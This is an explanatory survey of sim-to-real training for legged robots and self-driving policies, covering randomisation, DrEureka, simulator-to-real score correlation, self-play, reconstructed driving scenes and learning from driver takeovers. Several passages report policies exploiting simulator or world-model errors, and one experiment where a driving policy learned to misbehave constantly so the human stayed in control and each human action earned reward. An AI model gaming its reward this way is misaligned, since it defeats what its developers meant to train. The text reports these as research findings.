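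A robot trained in an accurate simulator moves less cautiously. Bjelonic and colleagues report that ANYmal, trained without dynamics randomisation, walked with straighter knees and used 32 per cent less energy per unit of weight and distance than an earlier version. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier result came from a different model, tested on a warmer day.

When the simulator's formulas are too simple to match the real robot at any setting, developers can learn a correction from recordings of real runs. ASAP, a 2025 method for agile movements on the Unitree G1 humanoid, learns how to alter the policy's commands in the simulator so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did. It then trains the policy further in the corrected simulator. The method requires a policy that already works well enough on the real robot to produce useful recordings.

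Developers can also recreate a robot's surroundings in simulation. SplatSim reconstructs real scenes from images and uses them in place of the simulator's graphics. Policies trained this way to control robot arms succeeded in 86 per cent of real attempts on average, compared with 97.5 per cent for policies trained on real data. Developers of self-driving cars reconstruct road scenes in a similar way.

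### Adapting while the robot moves

*Online adaptation* lets a robot adjust to new conditions as it moves, much as a person changes their walk within a step or two of stepping onto ice. In rapid motor adaptation, a 2021 method, the policy in the simulator receives a short code that summarises the exact friction, load and other conditions. A second network then learns to estimate this code from the robot's recent movements and commands. For example, if a command that usually bends the knee by 5 degrees bends it by only 3, the robot may be carrying something heavy. On the real robot, the policy uses the second network's estimate. The four-legged Unitree A1 adapted in a fraction of a second with this method.

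Newer systems often feed the recent history to a single network. Digit, a humanoid described by He and Xu, walked outdoors this way without any training on the hardware. TOCABI's policies use a network that compresses past sensor readings into 24 numbers, and a second network has to reconstruct the exact simulated state from those numbers.

These methods change the policy's inputs but not the policy itself. According to *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), they in effect select the best match among the training conditions. If none of those conditions resembles a soft mat, the robot has no suitable behaviour to select, which would explain why TOCABI could fall on the mat even though its policy used recent history. Adaptation reduces the over-caution that randomisation causes, since the robot can take long steps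 once it detects a good floor. However, adaptation still depends on the variety of conditions in the simulator.

### DrEureka: a language model chooses the reward and the randomisation

Engineers usually choose randomisation ranges by trial and error, as they do rewards. DrEureka adds this choice to Eureka's automated search for reward code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used GPT-4 as the language model and the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, for their main test. The method has four steps:

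1. GPT-4 writes and improves reward functions as in Eureka, but its instructions also require terms for safety, such as smooth movement, because policies often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors.
2. Software tests the best policy from this search in the simulator while changing one property at a time, such as friction or motor strength. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still works become the limits for that property.
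3. GPT-4 chooses which properties to randomise and sets a range for each within those limits. It does this 16 times.
4. Software trains a new policy for each of the 16 choices, and the team tests all of them on the real robot.

The robot was meant to run at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track. The table gives its average real speed.

| Reward | Randomisation | Metres per second |
|---|---|---|
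| Earlier researchers' design | Earlier researchers' design | 1.32 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Earlier researchers' design | 1.35 |
| DrEureka | Full limits from step 2 | 1.43 |
| DrEureka | Random ranges within the limits | 0.98 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, without the limits | 0.09 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 |
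| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 |

The largest improvement came from the reward. The policy did not walk at all on the real robot without the safety instruction, but reached 1.21 metres per second with it, before any randomisation. Good randomisation ranges then added about 0.45 metres per second. GPT-4's general knowledge of physics was not enough to set these ranges, since 15 of the 16 policies trained without the limits moved in a jerky and dangerous way. The limits alone were too wide, however. For friction they ran from 0 to 10, and policies trained on the full range pushed too hard with their legs.

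The average of 16 is the fairer figure to compare with the earlier design. The policies had trained with different ranges, so their simulated scores were not comparable, and the team could identify the best one only by testing all of them on the robot. The earlier design had also trained for a range of speeds, not only for 2 metres per second. In a second test, a robot hand turned a cube an average of 4.7 radians with DrEureka and 3.2 with an earlier human design. However, the hand held the cube for an average of only 16 of the 20 seconds with DrEureka, and never dropped it with the earlier design.

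Unlike DrEureka, *PyRUA-Dex* (2026), a method for two-armed manipulation, uses results from the real robot. Its coding agents, language models that write and run programs, write the robot's control program and test it in a simulated copy of the scene. After each round, the real robot runs the program, and the agents use any differences between the real and simulated results to update the simulation's physical properties or the rules of the task. Whether language models can take over choices that affect safety is an open question, according to He and Xu.

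### Fine-tuning on real data

A policy that almost works on the robot may need only a little further training on real data. In a 2019 grasping experiment that He and Xu describe, a policy trained only on simulated images succeeded in 70 per cent of real attempts, and in 91 per cent after further training on 5,000 real grasps. This success rate was comparable to that of a system trained on 580,000 real grasps.

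Such a large saving is harder to achieve with walking robots, because each failed attempt may end in a fall. One option is to adjust only a small part of the policy on the real robot. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) trains a humanoid's walking policy with a code that describes the simulated conditions, as in online adaptation. It then finds the code that works best on average across many simulated environments, and adjusts only that code during real trials. Far fewer values have to be learned from real data than if the whole network were retrained, but the robot can still only choose among behaviours it learned in simulation.

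*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) instead adapts a trained walking policy inside a learned model of the robot's dynamics, so the real robot doesn't have to do all the practice. It does this even when those dynamics lie outside the original randomisation ranges. The learned model has errors too, and a policy that trains in it for long can exploit them, as it would a simulator's. Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse at things it could do before, so He and Xu recommend testing old skills along with the new one. Robots that keep learning from their own work after deployment face the same problem on a larger scale.

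The figures for these methods come from different robots and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. He and Xu graded the main claims of 185 papers on robot learning, including many about transfer between tasks or robots. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated the effect of what the robot reused. Only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any.

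### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Developers also use simulators to decide which policy deserves a test on the robot. For this purpose, a simulator can give the wrong success rates as long as better policies score higher. Researchers usually check this with the Pearson correlation between simulated scores x and real scores y, where x̄ and ȳ are the averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

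A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. *GSWorld* (2025) tested two policies, ACT and π0, on a real arm and in a simulator built from reconstructed scenes. These are the success rates:

| Task | ACT, real | ACT, simulated | π0, real | π0, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a box | 50% | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| Pour sauce | 40% | 28% | 60% | 40% |
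| Stack cans | 50% | 42% | 40% | 32% |
| Arrange cans | 60% | 48% | 60% | 50% |

For these eight pairs, r is 460 ÷ √(504 × 550), or 0.87. The simulator gave the higher score to the better policy in all three tasks where the real results differed. But every simulated success rate was 6 to 20 percentage points too low, so a developer could not use the simulator to promise a customer a specific rate.

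A high correlation can also hide a large ranking error. *SimFoundry* (2026) therefore reports the *mean maximum rank violation* as well. For each policy, this metric finds the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across all policies. Suppose three policies succeed 80, 75 and 40 per cent of the time on real robots. If the simulator swaps the top two, the violation is (5 + 5 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 3 percentage points. If it swaps the lower two, the violation is (0 + 35 + 35) ÷ 3, or about 23 points.

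Recent manipulation studies report strong correlations between simulated and real results, although some rest on very few policies. *DREAM* (2026) found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks and ranked the policies correctly on both. However, it compared only three policies, which would come out in the right order by chance one time in six. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks. The evidence in *MolmoSpaces* (2026) is stronger because the real results came from a separate evaluation project. It found a correlation of 0.96 over 752 real attempts at picking up objects, while the results for opening and closing things were positive but less certain.

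The correlation between simulated and real results depends on the task. In *X2Real* (2026), it was 0.96 for success at general manipulation but 0.74 across all tasks. On one task, the policy succeeded in every real attempt and in 80 per cent of simulated ones, but it did the task differently in the two settings. Success rates don't show this difference, which could matter if the method used on the real robot damages objects or brings the arm close to a person.

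Developers can also use simulators to decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a policy that packed soft toys performed best after 5,000 training updates and much worse after 7,000, both in the simulator and on the robot. Each success rate on the robot came from only 16 to 27 attempts. With 10 successes in 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent, so some disagreement between simulated and real scores is due to chance.

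Simulated scores can be too high as well as too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used a simulator learned from data, which gave slightly inflated scores. The policies in that study, like those in *GSWorld* and *X2Real*, were trained on real recordings, so they could not have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. A policy trained by reinforcement learning inside the same simulator could learn to exploit them. Before relying on such a policy's simulated score, developers need to measure the correlation between simulated and real scores again, using policies trained that way.

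## Training driving policies in simulated traffic

A car's own movement is fairly easy to simulate. The driving simulators described below mostly use a short formula that treats the car as a bicycle, with a steered front wheel and a fixed rear one. Other road users are much harder to simulate, because a recording shows only how they responded to what the recording car did. A policy that learns by trial and error often does something else, such as pulling out two seconds earlier, and the recording doesn't show how others would have responded to that.

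Suppose the car pulls out at 10 metres per second, 20 metres ahead of a van travelling at 15. If the simulator replays a recording in which the van kept its speed, the van hits the car after 4 seconds. Many simulators instead control traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²)

s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv ÷ (2 × √(a × b))

Here v is the van's speed, v₀ the speed its driver prefers, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The driver wants a gap of s*, which depends on a minimum gap s₀, a time gap T, a normal acceleration a and a comfortable braking rate b. With the van at its preferred speed and s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 metre per second squared and b = 2 metres per second squared, s* is 51 metres. The van then brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared, with no reaction time.

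A policy trained against the replayed van learns never to pull out there, while one trained against the IDM van learns to act as if other drivers always make room. Some real drivers would brake, some would notice too late, and a few would speed up to close the gap.

### Three kinds of simulator

| Simulator | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract boxes | A map, traffic lights and the positions of road users | The next position of every road user |
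| Reconstructed scenes | Camera and laser recordings of a real drive | Camera images from new positions |
| Neural world models | Recent images and the car's next actions | Predicted images or video |

A box simulator represents every vehicle and pedestrian as a rectangle on a map. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared policies that received the recent positions of the eight nearest road users, 200 points on the road and ten points on the route. Each run lasted up to eight seconds. Box simulators are fast because they don't render images, but they can't reveal a policy's errors in interpreting camera images.

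A policy that uses a camera can practise briefly in a simulator that represents traffic as boxes. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a recorded image, lets it choose an action and simulates the next two seconds while the boxes replay recorded traffic. At each step, the policy loses one point for every metre between the car and an expert's path, and 30 points if the car overlaps another vehicle.

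Scene reconstruction supplies new images as the car moves. The usual method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as many soft, coloured blobs. Software adjusts their position, shape, colour and opacity until the rendered views match the recorded images. To colour a pixel, it blends the blobs from front to back. If a grey blob with an opacity of 0.6 lies in front of a red one with an opacity of 0.5, the pixel is 60 per cent grey and 20 per cent red, and the rest comes from whatever lies behind them. Each vehicle has its own blobs, so the software can move or remove it.

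A neural world model learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will see next, given what the car does. It can produce scenes that nobody recorded. But Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *RAD-2* that such models need a lot of computing and that their predictions drift over long sequences. Yang and colleagues point out that many world models predict pixels, while the training reward depends on whether the car kept a safe distance, made progress and obeyed the rules. Developers therefore need a way to extract the reward from the generated images, and this step can add errors of its own.

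### From imitation to self-play

In their 2022 paper *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Waymo researchers combined imitation learning with a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They used more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. In the most difficult test scenes, the combined method had over 38 per cent fewer failures than imitation alone. Imitation already performed well in easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly.

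*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), trained a driving policy through self-play, without human driving data. Copies of the policy control the vehicles in the simulator, so the traffic reacts and improves along with the policy. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, produced 1.6 billion km of driving. The policy beat earlier methods on three benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

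That average comes from simulation, and human drivers may behave differently from the simulated ones. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that only maximises reward may become unpredictable to people. For example, copies of the policy might all learn to squeeze through a junction with 20 centimetres to spare, which works as long as every driver expects it. *SPACeR* therefore adds a reward for behaviour that is likely under a large model of human driving.

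*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tests how much human driving is necessary. These are the rates of collisions that were the policy's fault, in IDM traffic:

| Maps used for self-play | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | – | – |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | – | – |
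| 50,000 | 3.8% | – | – |

When maps were scarce, half an hour of human driving data helped considerably, and it helped more than three hours did. But increasing the number of maps from 100 to 1,000 reduced the collision rate more than either amount of human data. Beyond 10,000 maps, the rate of at-fault collisions stopped falling, although the rate of all collisions still fell from 9.0 to 7.6 per cent.

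### Practising in reconstructed scenes

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that drives from camera images. The team, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese supplier Horizon Robotics, first trained it to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving. They then selected 4,305 clips of risky, dense traffic and reconstructed each one. They trained the policy further in 3,968 of these scenes and kept the other 337 for testing.

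RAD's reward consists of four penalties: for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path, and pointing too far away from the path's direction. Any of these events ends the run. There is no reward for progress, and deviation is measured from the nearest point on the human's path, so a car that never moves gets a perfect score unless the replayed traffic hits it. The incentive to drive has to come from imitation learning, which the team continued alongside reinforcement learning.

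| Training after the first imitation stage | Test scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% |
| 4 reinforcement steps per imitation step | 8.9% |
| 8 reinforcement steps per imitation step | 12.5% |

The best mixture reduced the number of scenes with a collision from about 77 to 30. Besides the four penalties, the training included terms that directly raise the probability of braking when there is a collision ahead, accelerating when there is one behind, and steering away from obstacles or back towards the human's path. Without these terms, the policy collided in 24.9 per cent of scenes, slightly more than with imitation only.

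The reward term for collisions from behind could discourage the policy from braking when it should. If the policy brakes for a pedestrian whom the recorded driver passed, the replayed car behind does not slow down and may hit the policy's car. Training then favours accelerating, although a real driver behind might have braked too. Gao and colleagues list the fact that other road users do not react to the policy among their system's limitations.

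Their second system, *RAD-2*, first learns from about 50,000 hours of driving. One network proposes 32 paths and another scores them. Reinforcement learning trains only the scoring network, since one reward per drive contains too little information to correct every point on a path. To improve the proposals, software lowers the speed on paths where the car came close to a collision and raises it where the car fell behind. The first network then learns to imitate the adjusted paths.

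The policy trains in a faster simulator that doesn't render images. The car's perception network has already turned each recorded set of images into a top-down grid of features. When the simulated car leaves the recorded path, software shifts and rotates this grid to match the car's new position. The other traffic still follows the recording.

*RAD-2* uses two rewards for each run:

safety = smallest time to collision during the run − longest time considered

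efficiency = 1 − (shortfall below 1.05 or excess above 1.10)

If the safety reward considers times to collision of up to 3 seconds, a car that comes within 1 second of a collision scores −2. Only the worst moment counts, so a run with five moments this close scores the same as a run with one. The efficiency reward compares the car's progress with that of the human driver in a clipped recording. A ratio of 1.07 scores 1, while ratios of 0.95 and 1.20 both score 0.9. The score falls at higher ratios so that the policy can't keep increasing it by driving faster.

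The algorithm, a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), needs no value function. It runs the same scene several times and compares the results:

advantage = (reward of this run − average of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four runs score −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, the average is −1 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The three better runs each have an advantage of +0.58, and the worst has −1.73. If all four scores were equal, there would be nothing to learn from them, so the team discarded scenes where the scores varied little. The car also followed each chosen path for eight steps before choosing again, which made it easier to tell which decision led to a result.

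In 512 risky test scenes in this simulator, *RAD-2* had a collision rate of 23.4 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for a planner trained by imitation. This is the 56 per cent reduction reported in the paper's abstract. In 256 reconstructed scenes, *RAD-2* collided in 25.0 per cent and the original RAD in 28.1 per cent, a difference of eight scenes. The abstract also reports "improved perceived safety and driving smoothness" on real roads, but does not give the distance driven or the number of takeovers.

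### Dangerous situations built from fleet logs

*World Engine* (2026), by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, first tests an imitation-trained driving policy on recorded scenes to find where it fails. The scenes are represented as boxes, and software flags those where the policy's planned path hits something or leaves the road. World Engine then reconstructs the flagged scenes with Gaussian splatting and varies the traffic.

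A learned diffusion model generates the variations by starting from random numbers and gradually turning them into plausible paths for all the road users together. The model takes the car's planned action into account, so the traffic can react to it. In one kind of variation, each nearby road user gets a destination up to 1 metre from the original. In another, software picks one of the three nearest road users and gives it almost the same destination as the car, which can produce an aggressive cut-in. Software then rejects scenes in which vehicles leave the road or a collision is unavoidable from the start.

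The version for public data uses this reward:

reward = collision factor × road factor × (5 × progress + 5 × time margin + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

The collision factor is 0 if the car causes a collision with a moving road user, 0.5 for one collision with a fixed object and 1 otherwise. The road factor is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. Progress is the distance the car covers as a fraction of the distance a rule-based planner could safely cover. The time margin is 1 if no collision would occur within a second at current speeds, and comfort is 1 if acceleration and steering stay within set limits.

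Over a whole scene, the formula gives 1 for a perfect drive, 0.83 for a smooth and safe drive that makes 60 per cent of the possible progress, and 0.58 for a car that stands safely still. Causing a crash with a moving vehicle scores 0, so this reward ranks standing still above crashing, unlike CaRL's reward for the CARLA simulator. But a policy that causes such crashes in 42 per cent of scenes and drives perfectly in the rest still scores at least as well on average as a car that never moves. Training also penalises departures from the original policy and includes ordinary recorded driving, to preserve the policy's ability to handle normal traffic.

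The team generated 31,508 training frames from 5,340 failures and tested the policies in 288 other difficult scenes, each four seconds long. A policy succeeds in a scene if it stays on the road and has no at-fault collision. The overall score uses almost the same formula as the reward.

| Further training | Success | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recorded difficult scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
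| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Closed-loop practice, no learned traffic | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Closed-loop practice with learned traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

Synthetic replays raised the success rate nearly as much as the full method, but the car made far less progress. The full method reached 88.9 per cent success and made slightly more progress than the original policy. However, IDM controlled the traffic in this test, so the results do not show how the policy would cope with drivers who refuse to make room.

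The team then applied the method to a policy for Huawei's driver-assistance system, using more than 80,000 hours of driving from over 100 Chinese cities. They trained the policy further on a mix of 1 million generated clips and 5 million ordinary ones. In simulation on the car's own computer, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5 per cent across 643 rare cases. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8 per cent in difficult scenes, and collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 per cent in ordinary scenes. These are relative reductions, so the number of collisions can't be worked out from them.

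### The road test in Shanghai

The road test compared the policy before and after this further training. Both versions drove an AITO M9, a production car, in development mode. The policy's output passed through only a lightweight control module before moving the car, so there were few other safeguards to hide the policy's mistakes.

| Route | Length | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Urban motorways and elevated roads | about 65 km | two, by day |
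| Town and residential roads | about 70 km | one, at night |

The three runs total about 200 km. The original policy needed one safety takeover and the retrained policy needed none. In the incident, a driver in the next lane began to merge, apparently unaware of the test car coming from behind. The original policy did not give way and tried to accelerate, and the other driver had to abandon the lane change abruptly. The retrained policy slowed down early in a similar situation, and neither vehicle had to swerve. At night, the retrained policy also got past an obstructed lane, a pedestrian crossing in poor light and a junction narrowed by construction.

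According to *World Engine*, these results show that the safety improvements carry over from simulation to real vehicles. The cut-in is a useful example because the training was meant to address such situations. But one takeover can't establish which policy is safer. If both policies were equally safe, a single takeover would still occur under the original policy half of the time. A car that needs a takeover every 200 km on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a 200 km test without one.

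The two policies also met different traffic, since no one can exactly repeat a cut-in on a public road. The team could not rule out that the training data included the same streets, although it could not have included the same encounters. The test does show that the retrained policy could drive a real car for 200 km, which benchmark scores and simulated collision rates cannot show.

### What companies have disclosed

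The project page for *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leads with a 45.5 per cent reduction in collisions, but in the paper that figure applies only to cut-ins. The page also gives a figure of "14×" for the extra recorded data supposedly needed to bring the same benefit. The policy in that experiment started from about 50,000 scenes, and the largest dataset tested had 103,288. The method did beat training on this larger dataset, but the figure of 14 comes from extending a trend line far beyond it.

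Huawei's system runs in more than a million vehicles, but the test used a development car, and the paper does not report that customers received the retrained policy. The reward formula above is from the version for public data. The paper says the industrial version has the same pipeline and learning objectives, with additional engineering, so its reward weights may differ.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes training a driving policy inside a neural world model, using scenes from the public NavSim dataset. In 1,000 simulated test scenes, the policy had fewer collisions, completed more scenarios and kept larger time margins than before this training. Because the test was also simulated, it may not show whether the policy had learned to exploit the world model's errors.

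In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train on logs of drivers' takeovers and use reconstructed scenes only for testing. They warn that gains in a simulator may not carry over to real vehicles. The paper's contact addresses include one at the carmaker Changan.

### Where the simulators mislead

Reconstructed images are best near the path that the recording car drove. If that car passed a parked van on the left, its camera never recorded what was behind the van, so a simulated car that passes on the right needs images that don't exist. *World Engine* reports visual errors when the simulated car strays far from the recording, and warns that they may affect what the policy learns. RAD ends a run when the car strays that far, because the images become too noisy. This keeps bad images out of training, but it also removes practice at recovering from large errors, which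 is one of the main reasons for closed-loop training. Reconstruction is also weaker for pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk, and for scenes in poor light.

*RAD-2* shifts a grid of recorded features instead of drawing images. This method assumes that the car stays level and at a constant height, and it cannot show a cyclist whom the cameras never recorded.

World models have too few crashes to learn from because human drivers usually avoid them. A model trained mostly on safe driving may therefore predict a safe ending for a dangerous manoeuvre. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that this bias causes systematic failures in dangerous situations. Suppose squeezing into a gap earns 1 point for time saved, a crash subtracts 100 points and the real chance of a crash is 5 per cent. The manoeuvre is then worth −4 points on average. If the model predicts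 a crash only 0.5 per cent of the time, the manoeuvre appears to be worth +0.5 points, and training makes it more common even though the reward is correct.

The paper addresses this problem with a model designed to predict safe and dangerous outcomes equally accurately. Training gives extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. The team checked the actions chosen with this model against sensor data that a research van recorded during staged pedestrian crossings.

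Adding dangerous events can cause the opposite error. If software steers a simulated driver into the car's path, some collisions may be unavoidable, and penalising them could teach the policy to be too cautious in ordinary traffic. *World Engine* removes scenes in which a collision is unavoidable at the start and penalises only collisions that are the car's fault. However, a collision can still become unavoidable later in a scene, and the rules for assigning fault can be wrong. Its traffic model is also less realistic for pedestrians and cyclists than for cars.

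The method can only find kinds of failure that already appear in the logs, so it will not reconstruct an unusual road layout that no car in the fleet has encountered. Repeating the process might uncover failures that remain or appear after retraining, but when the team tried several rounds with their small research model, its driving became unstable. They do not yet know whether larger models would avoid this.

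## Learning from drivers' takeovers

People who supervise an automated car mark many of its failures by taking control. The log of a takeover shows what the policy did beforehand and what the driver did afterwards, but not what would have happened if the driver had left the car alone. Developers therefore have to decide what a takeover means before they can train on it. Suppose a car approaches a cyclist without slowing down, and the driver brakes and steers around. There are three common ways to use this event:

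| Reading | Effect of training | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Lowers the value of what the policy did or was about to do | The policy was at fault |
| Demonstration | Makes the policy copy the driver's braking and steering | The driver acted well and in time |
| Preference | Makes the driver's action more probable relative to the policy's | The driver's action was the better of the two |

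### Takeovers as penalties

The simplest penalty is a reward of −1 when the driver takes over and 0 at every other step. Discounting then puts most of the blame on the last few actions, whether or not they caused the problem.

One possible reward gives +1 for each action the human takes and −1 for each action of the policy that the human overrides. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* why this fails. The car never carries out the overridden action, so the algorithm has no next state from which to calculate that action's value, and only the +1 remains. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned to misbehave all the time, because the human then stayed in control and each human action earned +1.

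Their own method uses no reward and sets the values directly. While the human is in control, the software records both the human's action and the action the policy would have taken. Training then minimises the sum of two losses, where Q is the estimated value of an action in a given state and γ is the discount factor:

takeover loss = (Q of human's action − 1)² + (Q of policy's action + 1)²

consistency loss = (Q of action taken − γ × highest Q in the next state)²

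The takeover loss applies only while the human is in control, but the consistency loss applies to every step and spreads the values to situations without a takeover. If braking for the cyclist has a value of 1 and γ is 0.9, the action just before it gets 0.9 and the one before that gets 0.81.

One limitation is that the method teaches the policy how to recover from trouble more directly than it teaches the policy to avoid it. In this example, the action that brought the car too close to the cyclist gets a high value because the formula treats the best response, the human's braking, as the next step. The −1 applies only to the actions the policy proposed after the human had taken over.

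In the MetaDrive simulator, a person supervised about 40,000 steps of driving and was in control for 37 per cent of them. The resulting policy completed 86 per cent of its test drives. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm completed 70 per cent after a million steps with the simulator's own reward. It crashed about 1,740 times in training, compared with 77 under human supervision. Without the consistency loss, the human-supervised policy completed only 22 per cent of its test drives. The team could repeat the experiments with people only a few times.

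Peng and colleagues assume that the supervisor pays attention throughout and always demonstrates good actions, and they report that poor demonstrations damage learning. They also treat it as approval when the supervisor does not take over.

### Takeovers as demonstrations

DAgger, Ross and colleagues' remedy for copying errors, needs an expert to supply the right action in situations the policy has reached. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this is awkward for a human driver. Either the driver turns a wheel that has no effect on the car, or control switches at random between driver and policy. People steer by feeling how the car responds, so both arrangements can make their steering worse.

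In human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes sole control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. Training minimises the usual imitation loss, which is the average difference between the policy's actions and the human's, over the original demonstrations and every step the human drove after a takeover. It excludes the policy's actions before the takeover, so it makes the recovery more probable without directly discouraging the error. For example, if the driver brakes 5 metres from a cyclist, the policy learns to brake at that distance. Kelly and colleagues say the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react.

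The team tested human-gated DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. The resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. The policy trained with ordinary DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while the one that only copied recorded driving had one collision and left the road six times. The team considered the test too short for firm conclusions.

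The takeovers also provided an estimate of where the policy was unreliable. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the more their outputs differed, the less familiar the situation probably was. The software recorded this disagreement at each takeover and set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of the values. In simulation, the policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations where the disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in situations where it was below.

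### Takeovers as preferences

A developer could fit a reward model to drivers' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula and then train a policy on that reward. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) combines these two steps by using the policy's own probabilities as the scores:

score of an action = β × ln(its probability now ÷ its probability before training)

loss = −ln σ(score of preferred action − score of rejected action)

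Here σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, use a variant called SimPO, which leaves out the comparison with the policy before training. With an adjustment of their own, the loss is

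loss = −ln σ(β × ln(P_driver ÷ P_policy) − m) + ln σ(−m)

P_driver is the probability that the policy assigns to the driver's action, and P_policy is the probability it assigns to its own most likely action. The margin m and β are both 0.1. Suppose the driver brakes when the policy assigns a probability of 0.1 to braking and 0.6 to keeping its speed. The loss is then about 0.098. It falls to 0.015 when the probability of braking is 0.3 and that of keeping speed is 0.4, and to zero once braking is the policy's most likely action.

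A late takeover can still give a correct comparison, because braking late is better than not braking. But a needless takeover teaches the policy to prefer the worse action. TakeAD's experiments could not test the effect of late or needless takeovers, because the driver was a rule-based program with exact information about the simulated traffic. It took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount.

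Liu and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate the program's actions and then applied the preference loss. These are the results after one round on 220 difficult routes in CARLA:

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Routes completed on time without violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Preference only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| Imitation, then preference | 65.9 | 34.9% |

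Liu and colleagues explain that imitation makes good actions more likely but doesn't suppress bad ones, and that the preference loss works poorly if the policy can barely produce the good action. After four rounds of collecting takeovers and retraining, the driving score reached 71.4 and the success rate 40.8 per cent, and then progress stopped. A hand-written rule that nudges a stationary car forward had already added 5.5 points to the driving score, more than the first round of training on takeovers did, but it did not improve the success rate.

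TakeVLA, the system in Gao and colleagues' *Learning from Mistakes*, also trains on the second before the takeover. The model writes a short sentence about what to do before it outputs a path. Since nobody demonstrated the right action in that second, the team trains only the sentence, for example to warn of a collision and call for a stop, and relies on the path to follow from it. In the first round, this raised the average time to collision from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds. Takeover data worked best as a fifth of the training mix. The model drove worst when the team left out ordinary driving, probably because it forgot some of its earlier skills. The takeovers again came from a rule-based program rather than a human driver.

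### A worked case: takeovers from cars on the road

*Improving While Deployed*, published by Ren and colleagues in November 2026, used takeovers recorded by production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover by a driver or safety tester. Of the raw takeovers, 35.8 per cent concerned navigation (such as missing a turn), 33.5 per cent lane changes and 22.3 per cent avoiding obstacles. Discarding recordings with missing or broken data left 11,162 segments, or about 186 hours. This filter did not check whether the driver had needed to take over.

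Ten times a second, the policy proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and selects one. Plain imitation would train it to reproduce the path the car took. But if the driver takes over two seconds into that path, the first two seconds contain the policy's mistake and the last four contain the driver's correction, so the policy would learn to make the mistake before correcting it.

Ren and colleagues therefore move the correction earlier:

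shifted position at time s = recorded position at time (s + Δ) − recorded position at time Δ

The time shift Δ takes five values, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds in half-second steps. With a shift of 1.5 seconds, a correction that began after two seconds begins after half a second. Shifting can also produce bad paths. At 10 metres per second, the same shift makes the car turn 15 metres earlier, perhaps into the kerb. The software replaces a shifted path with a random variation of the recorded path if the shifted path's initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its heading by more than 30 degrees. It also adds the policy's own 32 paths and three randomly stretched or squeezed versions of each of those. Including the recorded path, there are 134 candidates.

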